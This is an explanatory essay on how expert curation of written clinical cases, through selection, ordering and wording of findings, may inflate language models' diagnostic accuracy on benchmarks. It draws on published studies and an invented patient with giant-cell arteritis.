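# How expert curation of written cases affects AI diagnostic accuracy

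## How an illness becomes a written case

Researchers usually test the diagnostic ability of a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by giving it a written account of a patient and asking what disease the patient has. Clinicians and editors have already chosen which findings to mention, put the history in order, settled the wording and left out whatever seemed irrelevant. This work is called *curation*. A *static vignette* is a case that gives the model all the information at once, without requiring it to ask questions or order tests.

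Language models have done well on static vignettes, in some studies better than physicians who read the same cases. It is unclear how much of that success depends on expert curation. This matters in practice because people who type symptoms into a chatbot, and hospitals that run a model over raw records, give the model information that no one has curated.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) traces tests based on written cases to a 1959 paper by Ledley and Lusted, who proposed difficult cases as the standard for judging medical computing systems. The favourite source of cases has been the *clinicopathological conference* (CPC), a teaching case in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis and pathology findings then establish the correct one. The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) has published CPCs since 1923,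 when the physician Richard Cabot introduced the series at Massachusetts General Hospital. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, 2025) assembled 7,102 of them into a test for AI and describe the cases as "highly curated and information dense".

### Before anyone knows the diagnosis

Mrs Doyle, an invented patient, is a 72-year-old retired bus driver. She has giant-cell arteritis, which nobody has diagnosed yet. This inflammation of the arteries can cause blindness if untreated.

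A patient tells her family doctor that she is tired, that her knee is bad and that she has slept poorly since her sister moved in. She also has headaches, which she blames on new glasses. Her jaw aches when she eats, but she doesn't mention it because she has already told her dentist. The patient is therefore the first person to leave something out of the story, and she does so without knowing which details matter.

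Then the doctor asks where the headache is and whether the patient's scalp hurts when she combs her hair. It does, so the doctor asks about chewing, and she mentions that her jaw hurts. A more hurried doctor might have examined the knee and stopped there. This doctor doesn't know the diagnosis either, but has begun to suspect one and chooses questions accordingly. Some facts enter the record only because a doctor suspected something and asked about them.

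Afterwards the doctor writes a short note: new headache at the temples for five weeks, scalp tenderness, jaw claudication, no loss of vision. Mrs Doyle had said that toast makes her face tired, which the doctor recorded as "jaw claudication" (pain on chewing because the muscle gets too little blood). The doctor leaves out the sister and gives the knee half a line. "No loss of vision" is a *pertinent negative*, a normal or absent finding that a clinician reports because it counts against some diagnosis.

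Real notes also leave things out, though few studies have checked them against recordings. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with recordings for 49 visits to 11 clinicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs. For most kinds of content, most of the notes left out at least one aspect of the encounter. The transcript was accurately matched by 31 notes on issues the patient had raised and by 21 on issues the clinician had raised. The sample was small, nearly all men, and from one health system. The study also doesn't show whether the missing material would have helped anyone reach a diagnosis, and some of it surely wouldn't have.

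Her note joins the *chart*, the notes, results and orders that build up during her care. The chart also holds a nurse's remarks, a medication list, an old knee X-ray and a blood test for inflammation, which comes back very high. The doctor starts steroids and orders a biopsy of the artery at her temple. Many people write in a chart, and hardly any of them write for someone who will read all of it, so it repeats and sometimes contradicts itself.

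The woman's chart is less edited than the written case that comes later, but it already reflects her doctor's thinking. If the doctor had suspected a brain tumour, it would contain a brain scan and perhaps nothing about chewing.

### After the biopsy

The biopsy shows giant-cell arteritis. From here on, everyone who handles the story knows how it ends.

A trainee preparing the case for a conference leaves out the knee complaint and puts the headache first. She moves the trouble with chewing, which came up halfway through the visit, to the opening paragraph. She ends the account just before the biopsy so that readers still have a diagnosis to work out. She could also make the case harder by keeping an irrelevant cough as a decoy. An author who knows the diagnosis can make a case easier or harder to solve, and nothing guarantees that she will choose to help the reader.

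In a CPC, the discussant, the expert who discusses the case, has only the history and preliminary test results. Most discussants don't know the final diagnosis beforehand, but some do. When Buckley and colleagues compared AI-written discussions with the published ones, they excluded cases in which the discussant knew the final diagnosis or had helped care for the patient. The journal prints a lightly edited transcript in a fixed order: presentation of the case, the expert's discussion, further tests, and final diagnosis.

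McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, call the resulting cases "puzzles" with enough clues for a specialist to reason their way to the diagnosis. They add that a clinician would struggle to write anything so concise and complete at the start of an encounter. Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024), in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, similarly note that published case reports in general have a polished narrative style seldom found in ordinary health records.

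Mrs Doyle's doctor chose questions and tests while still guessing at the diagnosis, whereas the trainee and the editors chose words and facts after the biopsy report had come back. This difference matters when interpreting a model's test score. A hospital that runs a model over its charts will still benefit from doctors' guesses, since doctors will go on asking questions and ordering tests, but it will never have the benefit of hindsight. A patient alone with a chatbot has neither a doctor's guesses nor hindsight to shape what the model reads.

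Some polished summaries are written by clinicians who don't know the diagnosis, such as the letters that refer patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people with undiagnosed illnesses. Buckley and colleagues gave 72 of these letters to their diagnostic system, CaBot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its first choice was correct in 35 cases (48.6%), although for 46 of the 72 patients the answer counted as correct was only the network's leading hypothesis. A clinician who hasn't settled on a diagnosis may still have listed the correct one in the letter as one of several possibilities. In a subset of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis, CaBot's first choice was correct in six (23.1%).

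### The benchmark builder edits again

To turn published cases into test questions, someone has to decide which cases to use, where to cut them and what to remove. McDuff and colleagues started with 326 clinicopathological conferences from 2013 to 2023 and excluded those about treatment decisions, which left 302. They extracted the history of the present illness from each case by hand, and the median length of these histories was 1,031 words. Their model could read only text, so it did not get the images or the laboratory tables.

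*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) went much further than this light editing. It started with 98,994 case reports from an open archive of medical papers and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", on the assumption that such reports discuss competing diagnoses. Then o4-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote each report as a teaching case. The published instructions name the NEJM's CPCs as the template. They tell the model to find the "ideal breakpoint" in the story, present only what the clinicians knew before they had a working list of diagnoses, and remove any wording that hints at the answer. The model is in the same position as the trainee, because it has the entire report, including the diagnosis, when it writes the case.

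The same model graded the reports. Wu and colleagues removed those with sparse presentations, no stated diagnosis, or fewer than two plausible alternatives, which left 19,428. A second model, Google's gemini-2.5-pro, checked each rewritten case against its source. It flagged problems such as a diagnosis that a reader could not reasonably deduce from the facts given. Wu and colleagues discarded every flagged case, about a quarter of the remaining cases, which left 14,489, or roughly one in seven of the original reports. For the test set, they chose 897 cases whose reasoning had scored high for transparency and for the need to combine several clues.

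The resulting set includes only cases that two language models judged could be diagnosed from the text, a condition real patients don't have to meet. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and found 98% free of invented details. In 92%, they judged that the diagnosis was faithful to the article and that a reader could reasonably infer it.

The remaining 8% show that editing can also remove what a reader needs. The one full example that Wu and colleagues print concerns a 47-year-old woman with a small breast lesion. The rewritten case reports a needle biopsy showing ductal carcinoma in situ, a common early breast cancer, and ends when she chooses surgery. The correct answer is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare tumour. The reasoning that accompanies the case depends on how the tumour cells looked under the microscope and how they took up a stain, but the case mentions neither. Even a perfect diagnostician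 could probably not reach the answer from that text. Her chart would have included the pathology report once the surgeons had a specimen.

Other researchers remove the narrative. A 2026 study, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...*, reduced 5,213 published case reports to standardised lists of features before generating the prompts. The best language model ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, and the study found that language models were less accurate than older rare-disease software.

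### How models score on the finished cases

A model that reads a CPC usually answers with a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, ranked by likelihood. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the correct disease comes first. *Top-k accuracy* is the share in which it appears among the first k. If a model reads Mrs Doyle's case and answers "tension headache, giant-cell arteritis, jaw joint disorder", its answer counts as correct for top-3 accuracy but not for top-1.

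The early scores were modest. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid for complex medical cases* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 75 consecutive cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases and in the top three in 42%.

McDuff and colleagues used their 302 CPCs to compare AMIE, a Google model with extra medical training, with 20 board-certified internists. Working alone, AMIE had a top-1 accuracy of 29.2% and a top-10 accuracy of 59.1%. The internists, with no search engine or reference books, scored 15.9% and 33.6%. Both read the same case narrative, but the internists could also see the images and tables. The internists gave shorter lists, with a median of six diagnoses, but shortening AMIE's lists to match barely changed its score.

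This comparison controls for the difficulty of the cases, since AMIE and the physicians were given the same ones, but it doesn't control for curation. A large part of a physician's skill lies in getting from "toast makes my face tired" to the sentence in the note, and here someone else had already done that for both. The result therefore applies to reasoning from a finished account, where AMIE was clearly better than generalists working without aids.

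The best-known result is for o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the model all 143 diagnostic CPCs published from 2021 to September 2024, and two physicians marked its answers. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, and by then newer models had replaced o1-preview, as noted in the paper.

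The *Science* version also cautions that several of the tests depend on clinicians' careful work to curate and "clean up" the cases, so the scores may overstate how well models would do on messier data. That suspicion is reasonable, but the CPC scores can't confirm it because they all come from curated cases.

### Defining the curation effect

What one would want to know is this: for the same patients and the same model, how much higher is accuracy on the curated text than on the uncurated material? Write cᵢ = 1 if the model diagnoses patient i correctly from the curated text and 0 if it doesn't, and let uᵢ be the same for the uncurated material. Over N patients,

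curation effect = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − uᵢ).

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients from the edited cases and 50 from their charts, so the effect of editing is 20 percentage points. Comparing the results patient by patient might also show that the model diagnosed 25 patients correctly only from the edited case and 5 only from the chart. Those five would be worth examining because the editing probably removed something useful. The effect can also be negative, as the breast tumour example suggests.

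Mrs Doyle's chart is uncurated only in comparison with her CPC, because it already reflects her doctor's questions and choice of tests. Comparing the CPC with the chart mostly measures what hindsight added, while comparing it with her own words also measures the doctor's work and would presumably give a larger figure. Researchers therefore have to state which two points in the chain they are comparing. They should also end the chart where the written case ends, or the model will get test results in one version that it lacks in the other.

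Studies of this kind exist, but they are harder to run than a CPC test, and most make only part of the comparison. For example, the version of the o1-preview paper published in *Science* includes a trial on real emergency department records, and *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned CPCs into interactive cases that a model must investigate step by step. When the patients or tasks differ between the two sides of a comparison, the effects of other factors can be mistaken for an effect of curation.

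### What can pass for a curation effect

Buckley and colleagues point out that CPCs lean towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. Mrs Doyle's fairly typical arteritis would probably never be selected. A model could therefore score 70% on both CPCs and ordinary patients' charts even if curation helped it, because clearer write-ups could offset the difficulty of the CPC cases.

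CPCs are published with their answers, so a model's training data may include them, whereas hospital charts are normally private. If a model does better on a CPC than on a chart, it may have memorized the answer. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases from before and after October 2023, when its training data ended. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.59).

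That is some reassurance, though less than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with 87 of 109 earlier cases and 25 of 34 later ones. With only 34 later cases, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about −10 to +23 points, so a sizeable memory effect is still possible.

McDuff and colleagues searched AMIE's training text for long passages from the cases. On the 56 cases with no such overlap, top-1 accuracy was higher than on the full set (35.4% against 29.2%) and top-10 accuracy was lower (55.4% against 59.1%), which doesn't look like memorization. It is less clear how many cases overlapped, because the preprint *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) reports 51 of 302, while the 2025 article lists 249 with partial overlap.

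A multiple-choice question lists the correct diagnosis among its options. If the options for Mrs Doyle include giant-cell arteritis, the model only has to recognise it, and with five options a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. Wu and colleagues note that GPT-4o and similar models had passed 90% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The best model in their free-response test reached 64.5%, even with ten attempts per case. Format can't explain that whole gap, because the MedQA cases are also shorter and closer to the textbook. But anyone who compares a multiple-choice score on vignettes with a free-text score on charts will find a large drop and may wrongly attribute it to the charts.

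The same answers can yield very different percentages under different scoring rules. On the 143 CPCs, o1-preview scores 52% if the correct diagnosis must come first, 78.3% if it may appear anywhere on the list, and 97.9% if very close or potentially helpful diagnoses also count. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 on 104 complex cases. GPT-4 scored 31.7% for the exact diagnosis and 71.2% for naming a disease from the right chapter of the International Classification of Diseases, which is roughly the right organ system.

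Markers who agree on the rule can still disagree about how specific an answer must be. McDuff and colleagues suspect this is why their results differed from an earlier team's on the same 70 cases. Allowing repeated attempts also raises scores. In Wu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 solved 43.0% of 302 CPCs with one attempt and 62.3% when a correct answer in any of ten attempts counted.

o3's 43.0% is nine points below o1-preview's 52%, although o3 is the newer model. Little can be concluded about either model from this gap, because the two teams used different sets of CPCs, and Wu and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers while Brodeur and colleagues used physicians. Such differences would also hide a nine-point effect of curation unless one marker graded the curated and uncurated versions together, using the same rule.

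## Choosing which findings to report

When the trainee wrote up Mrs Doyle's case, she dropped the bad knee and the sister who had moved in, and she kept the aching jaw. Her choices leave the reader with less text to sort through and less that could mislead. They also show what she thought was important. Someone who had never heard of giant-cell arteritis could guess that the jaw had something to do with the answer, just because she included it.

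That hint is a *selection signal*, meaning information about the diagnosis that comes from somebody having reported or tested something, in addition to the finding or result itself.

A perfect reader would gain nothing from the shorter text. Patients with arteritis are presumably no more likely than other patients to have a sister move in, so that detail wouldn't change a perfect reader's estimate of the probability of arteritis. Clutter harms only readers who are bad at ignoring it, so it should harm better models less. Selection signals don't become less useful as models improve. Better models may get more out of them, but no model can use them when nobody has chosen the findings.

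### A mention as evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more often it occurs in patients with a disease than in patients without it. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose people can catch a disease from cats, and 75% of patients with the disease own a cat, compared with 25% of patients without it. Owning a cat then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 1% of all patients have the disease, the odds start at 1 to 99, and learning that a patient owns a cat raises them to 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%.

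Someone reading a written case doesn't observe the cat, only the author's mention of it. For a mention to occur, the patient must own a cat and the author must decide to report it. Write D for the disease, F for the finding and R for the author's decision to report it. Then

P(F and R | D) = P(F | D) × P(R | F, D),

and the same holds for patients without the disease. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the mention:

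[P(F | D) ÷ P(F | not D)] × [P(R | F, D) ÷ P(R | F, not D)].

The left-hand bracket is the ordinary likelihood ratio of owning a cat, which is 3. The right-hand bracket is the selection signal. Suppose authors mention the cat for 90% of cat owners who have the disease and for 10% of those who don't. The selection signal is then 9, and multiplying the two brackets gives the mention a likelihood ratio of 27. This raises the same 1% probability to about 21%.

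Counting patients gives the same answer:

| 100,000 invented patients | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| Patient owns a cat | 750 | 24,750 | 2.9% |
| Case mentions a cat | 675 | 2,475 | 21.4% |
| Case doesn't mention a cat | 325 | 96,525 | 0.3% |

Omissions are also evidence. If the case doesn't mention a cat, the probability drops from 1% to about 0.3%. With these numbers, stating that the patient has no cat would lower it by exactly the same amount.

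This assumes that the author knows or suspects the disease. An author with no idea of the diagnosis would mention cats equally often for owners with and without the disease. The right-hand bracket would then equal 1, and mentioning a cat would be no stronger evidence of the disease than owning one.

Mrs Doyle's doctor was in between, with a suspicion but no biopsy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor suspects the cat disease in 60% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't, whether or not they own a cat. The doctor records a cat for 90% of owners when suspicious and for 10% otherwise. The record then mentions the cat for 58% of owners with the disease and 14% of owners without it. The mention has a likelihood ratio of about 12 and raises the probability of the disease to about 11%. A record shaped by a doctor's suspicion therefore carries a smaller diagnostic signal than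 one written with hindsight, but the signal is still large.

Mentioning a finding can also mislead the reader. An editor who wants a harder case might use the cat as a decoy, mentioning it for 80% of owners without the disease and only 20% of owners with it. The mention then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, so a reader who knew the editor's habits should treat it as slight evidence against the disease.

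A reader also can't simply multiply such ratios together. If a case mentions a cat, a scratch and a swollen gland, all three may be there because of one suspicion. Once the reader has inferred that suspicion from the cat, the scratch adds less evidence than it would have on its own.

Language models learn about diseases largely from text, including published cases. From these cases, they can learn how often authors mention cats when the diagnosis is this disease, which corresponds to the ratio of 27. Suppose a clinic gives the model a form on which every patient answers a question about pets. The form records every cat owner's cat, so the correct ratio is 3. A model that still applied 27 would estimate a 21% chance of the disease when the correct figure was 3%. The arithmetic shows only that this mistake is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether models make it.

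### Early programs and the people who fed them

Before language models, a person had to choose the findings by hand because diagnostic programs couldn't read a case. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh developed INTERNIST-1 in the 1970s to diagnose across all of internal medicine. Its user typed in findings from a fixed vocabulary of about 3,550 terms. Pople (1982) wrote in *Internist-I transcript* that the user started with "whatever positive findings he chooses to divulge".

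The program compared these findings with its profiles of more than 500 diseases and gave each disease a score. A finding that the disease could explain added 1 to 80 points, depending on how strongly it suggested that disease. The program subtracted up to 40 points for a finding that the disease could not explain, and up to 30 for one that the disease usually causes but the patient lacked. If the user entered nothing about a finding, the program treated it as unknown and could ask about it later.

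INTERNIST-1 therefore scored only the findings themselves, not the user's choice to enter or omit them. That choice still mattered a good deal. In one published run, on a woman with jaundice and an enlarged liver, the user entered 50 positive findings and 15 negative ones. One of the negative findings, no history of chronic alcoholism, took 15 points off the score for alcoholic hepatitis under the scoring rules. If the user had not entered it, the score would have stayed the same until the program asked about it.

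*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 NEJM conferences from 1969, which contained 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the patients' hospital doctors got 28, and the expert discussants got 35.

The program received only findings that the journal had printed before the pathology report. But members of the project had already read the final diagnoses of 42 cases to exclude any whose disease was missing from the program's knowledge base. If the same people then typed in the findings, knowing the diagnosis could have influenced which ones they chose.

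Tang and Ng (2006), in *Googling for a diagnosis*, used a much simpler tool, Google. The two doctors took 26 diagnostic cases that the NEJM had published in 2005, chose three to five search terms for each without looking at the answer, and searched for them. From the results, they selected up to three diagnoses for each case that seemed to fit. One of these was correct in 15 cases (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 77%).

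Google's contribution to the diagnoses is hard to separate from the doctors'. Tang and Ng looked for unusual combinations, such as "cardiac arrest sleep", and avoided terms that would bring up too many diseases. A doctor who can reduce a long case to three telling words has already done much of the diagnosis. One was training in respiratory and sleep medicine and the other was a rheumatologist, and they acknowledged that the diagnosis was sometimes evident to them and could have affected the terms they chose. They also expected patients to have less success with the same search engine.

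A language model can read the whole case, so nobody has to pick search terms any more. But the text still reflects the author's choice of findings, and researchers can test the effect of that choice by removing or adding findings.

### Taking out the normal findings

Buckley and colleagues removed pertinent negatives from cases in CPC-Bench, the test they built from the NEJM conferences. Physicians first marked the test results and examination findings in a sample of cases as either abnormal or "explicitly not abnormal". The second label covered findings a clinician has to look for and a patient wouldn't volunteer, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. The team checked a language model against the physicians' work and used it to label the remaining cases. They then deleted the normal findings from 377 conferences published between January 2015 and February 2025 and asked models for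 a diagnosis.

Top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 to 3% on average across the models. If that means percentage points, the net loss is roughly 8 to 11 cases out of 377. For any single model, a drop this small could easily be due to chance. For instance, if the deletion changed the outcome in a tenth of the cases, the 95% margin of error would be about three points either way.

The small size of the drop is surprising, because doctors value pertinent negatives highly. One explanation is that omitting a normal finding conveyed the same information as stating it. Teaching cases rarely leave out an important abnormality, so a reader who finds no mention of swollen lymph nodes can assume there were none. INTERNIST-1 couldn't make that assumption, but a language model trained on many such cases might. If so, deleting normal findings from an emergency department record could reduce accuracy more, since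 a finding may be missing there only because nobody checked for it.

The deletion may also remove two clues that partly cancel out. Mrs Doyle's note includes the words "no loss of vision". Her good eyesight counts slightly against giant-cell arteritis, which can cause blindness. But the fact that her doctor recorded it counts in favour, because a doctor who does so for a patient with a headache is probably worried about arteritis. Deleting the words removes both clues, so the model's score may barely change even if each had some weight. Deleting "the CT scan did not show a mass" likewise hides the fact that somebody ordered a scan.

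The experiment tests only part of the author's selection, because it kept the abnormal findings that the author had chosen from everything wrong with the patient. To measure the value of that choice, researchers could ask someone who doesn't know the diagnosis to cut the same chart to the same length. Both versions would then be equally free of clutter, so any difference in accuracy would come from what the author knew.

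### Adding a detail that doesn't belong

If models treat a mention as evidence, an irrelevant mention should mislead them. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. To build their test, MedDistractQA, they had GPT-4o write one extra sentence for each of MedQA's exam-style questions. The sentence used a medical term from a wrong answer but had no bearing on the patient. In some questions the term appeared in a joke or a figure of speech, and in others it described a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

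One question describes a man found on the floor outside his apartment, drowsy and smelling of alcohol. The extra sentence is about his aunt's friend, who carries candy because her blood sugar runs low. GPT-4o answered that the man had low blood sugar and cited the candy in support. In another question, a patient jokes that the plot of a mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA.

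Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. Commercial models lost just under 4% on average, and general open-source models lost nearly 11%. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the least affected. Models that scored higher on the original questions also tended to lose less, which is consistent with distraction being a weakness of the models.

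Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *EXCISE*, giving MedDistractQA to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also added a harder version, for which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote up to eight distracting sentences for every wrong option. They kept the sentence that most pushed that same model towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the questions, and neither found one where the added sentence changed the correct answer.

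The nine models lost 7 to 13 percentage points on MedDistractQA and 19 to 32 on the harder test. Five of them scored as follows:

| Model | Original questions | MedDistractQA | Harder distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on | 77.5% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Phi-4 | 70.9% | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3% | 65.2% | 51.9% |

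Reasoning before answering made Qwen3-8B more accurate and less distractible, but the model still lost about 20 points on the harder test. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025 and are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results can't be carried over to the leading commercial models of 2026.

The direction of the errors makes this experiment useful for understanding curation. The models chose the option that the added sentence pointed to 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they had without it, whereas clutter alone should make a model worse in no particular direction. Hong and colleagues also tried irrelevant sentences that pointed to the *correct* option. These sentences, such as a remark about somebody's parrot, carried no information about the patient, yet adding them raised the average score of four models from about 65% to 78.5%.

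GPT-4o's use of the word "hint" suggests that models treat every detail in an exam question as relevant. This is reasonable, since question writers seldom include a detail such as a parrot without a reason. Alternatively, language models may favour words they have recently processed, regardless of their role in the text. The results don't settle which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the mention itself changes the answer, so an author who mentions the right details can raise a model's score by more than the medical content justifies.

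It is less clear how much harm ordinary clutter does. Every distractor in these tests came from a wrong answer, whereas Mrs Doyle's sister and her knee don't point to any rival diagnosis. A sentence of real small talk is therefore probably less harmful than one of these distractors. But a chart contains far more than one stray sentence, and some of what it contains concerns other diseases the patient really has.

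Vishwanath and colleagues also tested the effect of adding passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, which a search system had picked as relevant to each question. Accuracy changes ranged from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 10.3%. Most models did worse, so extra text can evidently reduce accuracy even when nobody designed it to mislead.

#### Whether a model can do its own editing

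A model that could ignore irrelevant information would need less help from a human editor. Telling models to ignore it made no significant difference in Vishwanath and colleagues' tests, and changed accuracy on the harder distractors by half a point or less in Hong and colleagues' tests. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B described the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

Asking the model to rewrite the case before answering worked better. On the harder distractors, this raised accuracy by 15.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 2.8 for Qwen3-8B. The gain depended on whether the rewritten case left out the distractor. When it stayed in, accuracy rose by less than a point.

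Hong and colleagues' own method finds the sentence with the most influence on the model's answer, then compares the model's internal representation of that sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. If the two match poorly, the method switches off the model's attention to that sentence. Attention is the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier words when processing later ones. Across three models, accuracy on the harder test rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points, while accuracy on the original questions fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points.

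The comparison step is essential because the most influential sentence in an ordinary question is often the key finding. When Hong and colleagues blocked that sentence without checking whether it fitted, accuracy on the original questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points, which suggests that an editor can do real damage by cutting a single sentence. The drop was considerably larger than the 2 to 3% that other models lost on CPC-Bench when all the normal findings were removed, although the tests differ and this method deliberately picks the sentence that matters most.

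The models' representations did contain much of the information needed to spot a distractor. Among questions where the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, that sentence was the worst-fitting one in 78 to 93% of cases, compared with about 15% by chance. Better training might therefore teach models to ignore such sentences, but it couldn't restore the selection signal in a record where nobody had selected the findings.

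### Exam questions and published case reports

Exam writers can invent a patient who has exactly the findings the question requires. A case report is also edited, but it describes a real patient, whose illness may not fit the textbook. Models might therefore do better on exam questions than on case reports about the same diseases.

Shieh, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*, found such a difference with GPT-4. They matched 63 practice questions for the US licensing exam with 63 published case reports on the same diseases. The model answered 54 of the exam questions correctly (85.7%) and listed the right diagnosis among its top three for 47 of the case reports (74.6%).

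It is tempting to treat the 11-point gap as the price of a less tidy story, but too many other things differ. One is the multiple-choice format of the exam questions. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 scored over 90% when they had to choose between the right answer and one wrong one, and each further wrong option lowered their accuracy. For the case reports, GPT-4 had no options to choose from, but it could make three attempts. If only its first choice counts, it solved 33 of the 63 case reports, or 52.4%, and the gap grows to 33 points. (The 70.2% in the paper's abstract is the share of the 47 successes in which the correct diagnosis came first.)

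The two sets of questions also differed in what they asked for. Only 33 of the 109 exam questions in the full study asked for a diagnosis. The others asked about things like treatment or the next step in care, so at least 30 of the 63 matched questions did not ask for a diagnosis.

Shieh and colleagues also edited the case reports. They kept the history and cut whatever would have given away the diagnosis, such as the analysis of joint fluid in a report on septic arthritis. This editing was necessary for a meaningful test, but it means that people who knew the diagnosis decided what information GPT-4 received in both halves of the comparison.

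Finally, published case reports, like CPCs, tend to describe unusual cases. Many of GPT-4's mistakes involved very rare diseases or diseases that looked like something else. In one report, an infant had VACTERL association, a rare combination of birth defects, but showed mainly breathing problems. GPT-4 suggested pneumonia, bronchiectasis and tuberculosis. An exam writer could have invented an infant with more of the typical defects.

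With so few cases, even the size of the gap is uncertain. Treating the two sets as independent gives a rough 95% interval from −3 to +25 points. The results are compatible with a substantial advantage for exam-style writing, but they don't establish one.

### The words around a picture

The same problem arises in tests that appear to measure image interpretation. In the NEJM's Image Challenge, readers see a clinical image, usually with a short description of the patient, and choose one of five diagnoses. A model with a high score may be good at interpreting images, or it may have worked out the answer from the description.

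In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and ByteDance's Doubao on 272 such cases published between 2009 and March 2025. Each model first saw only the image, then the image with its text. With both, Claude 3.7 scored 89.0%, GPT-4o 88.6% and Doubao 71.0%. Adding the text raised accuracy by 28 to 42 points, depending on the model. This implies that Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o scored roughly 47 to 61% on the image alone, compared with 20% for random guessing.

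The text clearly matters a lot, but some of its influence is legitimate. A dermatologist also wants to know the patient's age and how long the rash has been there, and doctors who read scans normally get some context too. Sheng and colleagues cite earlier radiology work in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, named the most likely diagnosis in 8% of cases without clinical context and in 29% with it.

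However, an editor who knows the diagnosis can hint at it in two sentences of context. For example, a photograph of a swollen gland in a boy's armpit might come with a note that his family got a kitten last month. The editor mentions the kitten because the boy has cat-scratch disease, and a model could choose the right option without processing the photograph. The text might also help a model recognise a published case from its training data.

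A third run with only the text would show how often this happens. If Claude 3.7 scored 85% from the text alone, the images would add only four points, and the test would mostly measure how well a model reads an editor's summary. If it scored 50%, the model would need both the text and the images to reach 89%. Sheng and colleagues didn't include such a run, so their results fit either possibility.

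## The order and wording of the history

After choosing which facts to report, an editor still has to decide how to order and word them. Mrs Doyle might describe her headache like this: "It came on about when I got the new glasses, five weeks ago, and it never quite goes. It's here, at the sides. I was never one for headaches. Combing my hair hurts, and toast makes my face tired." Her doctor would write, "72-year-old woman with a new, subacute, persistent headache at both temples, scalp tenderness and jaw claudication."

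Clinicians call a short summary like the doctor's a *problem representation*. Bordage, who studied how doctors reason, called words such as "new" and "persistent" *semantic qualifiers*. *Using the Chief Complaint Driven Medical History* explains that they are abstractions from the patient's story that come in opposing pairs and help distinguish competing diagnoses. For example, "new" rather than "recurrent" makes migraine less likely, because migraine usually begins much earlier in life, and "subacute" rather than "sudden" makes a bleed in the brain less likely.

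The summary also puts the headache, scalp and jaw symptoms side by side. In the consultation they came up minutes apart, with talk of a knee and a sister in between, and a reader could easily miss the connection. Telling events in sequence helps in a similar way. A rash suggests a drug reaction if it appeared after an antibiotic was taken, but not if it was already there. If every event is dated, a reader can work out the sequence from any order of telling, but may not do so.

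Precise medical terms can add a doctor's interpretation to the patient's account. Changing "toast makes my face tired" to "jaw claudication", for example, adds the opinion that the muscle is short of blood. Medical texts use the term largely in connection with giant-cell arteritis, so it points a language model towards that disease far more strongly than the remark about toast, which could equally come from someone with a bad tooth. If the doctor has misjudged the symptom, the term will point the model towards a wrong diagnosis just as strongly.

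Research on people gives some reason to doubt that the wording itself improves diagnostic accuracy. *Problem formulation by medical students* describes Bordage and Chang's finding that people who used more semantic qualifiers to describe cases diagnosed them more accurately. Nendaz and Bordage then taught students to use more qualifiers, and the students did, but their accuracy didn't change. Perhaps doctors find the right qualifiers because they have already partly worked out the diagnosis.

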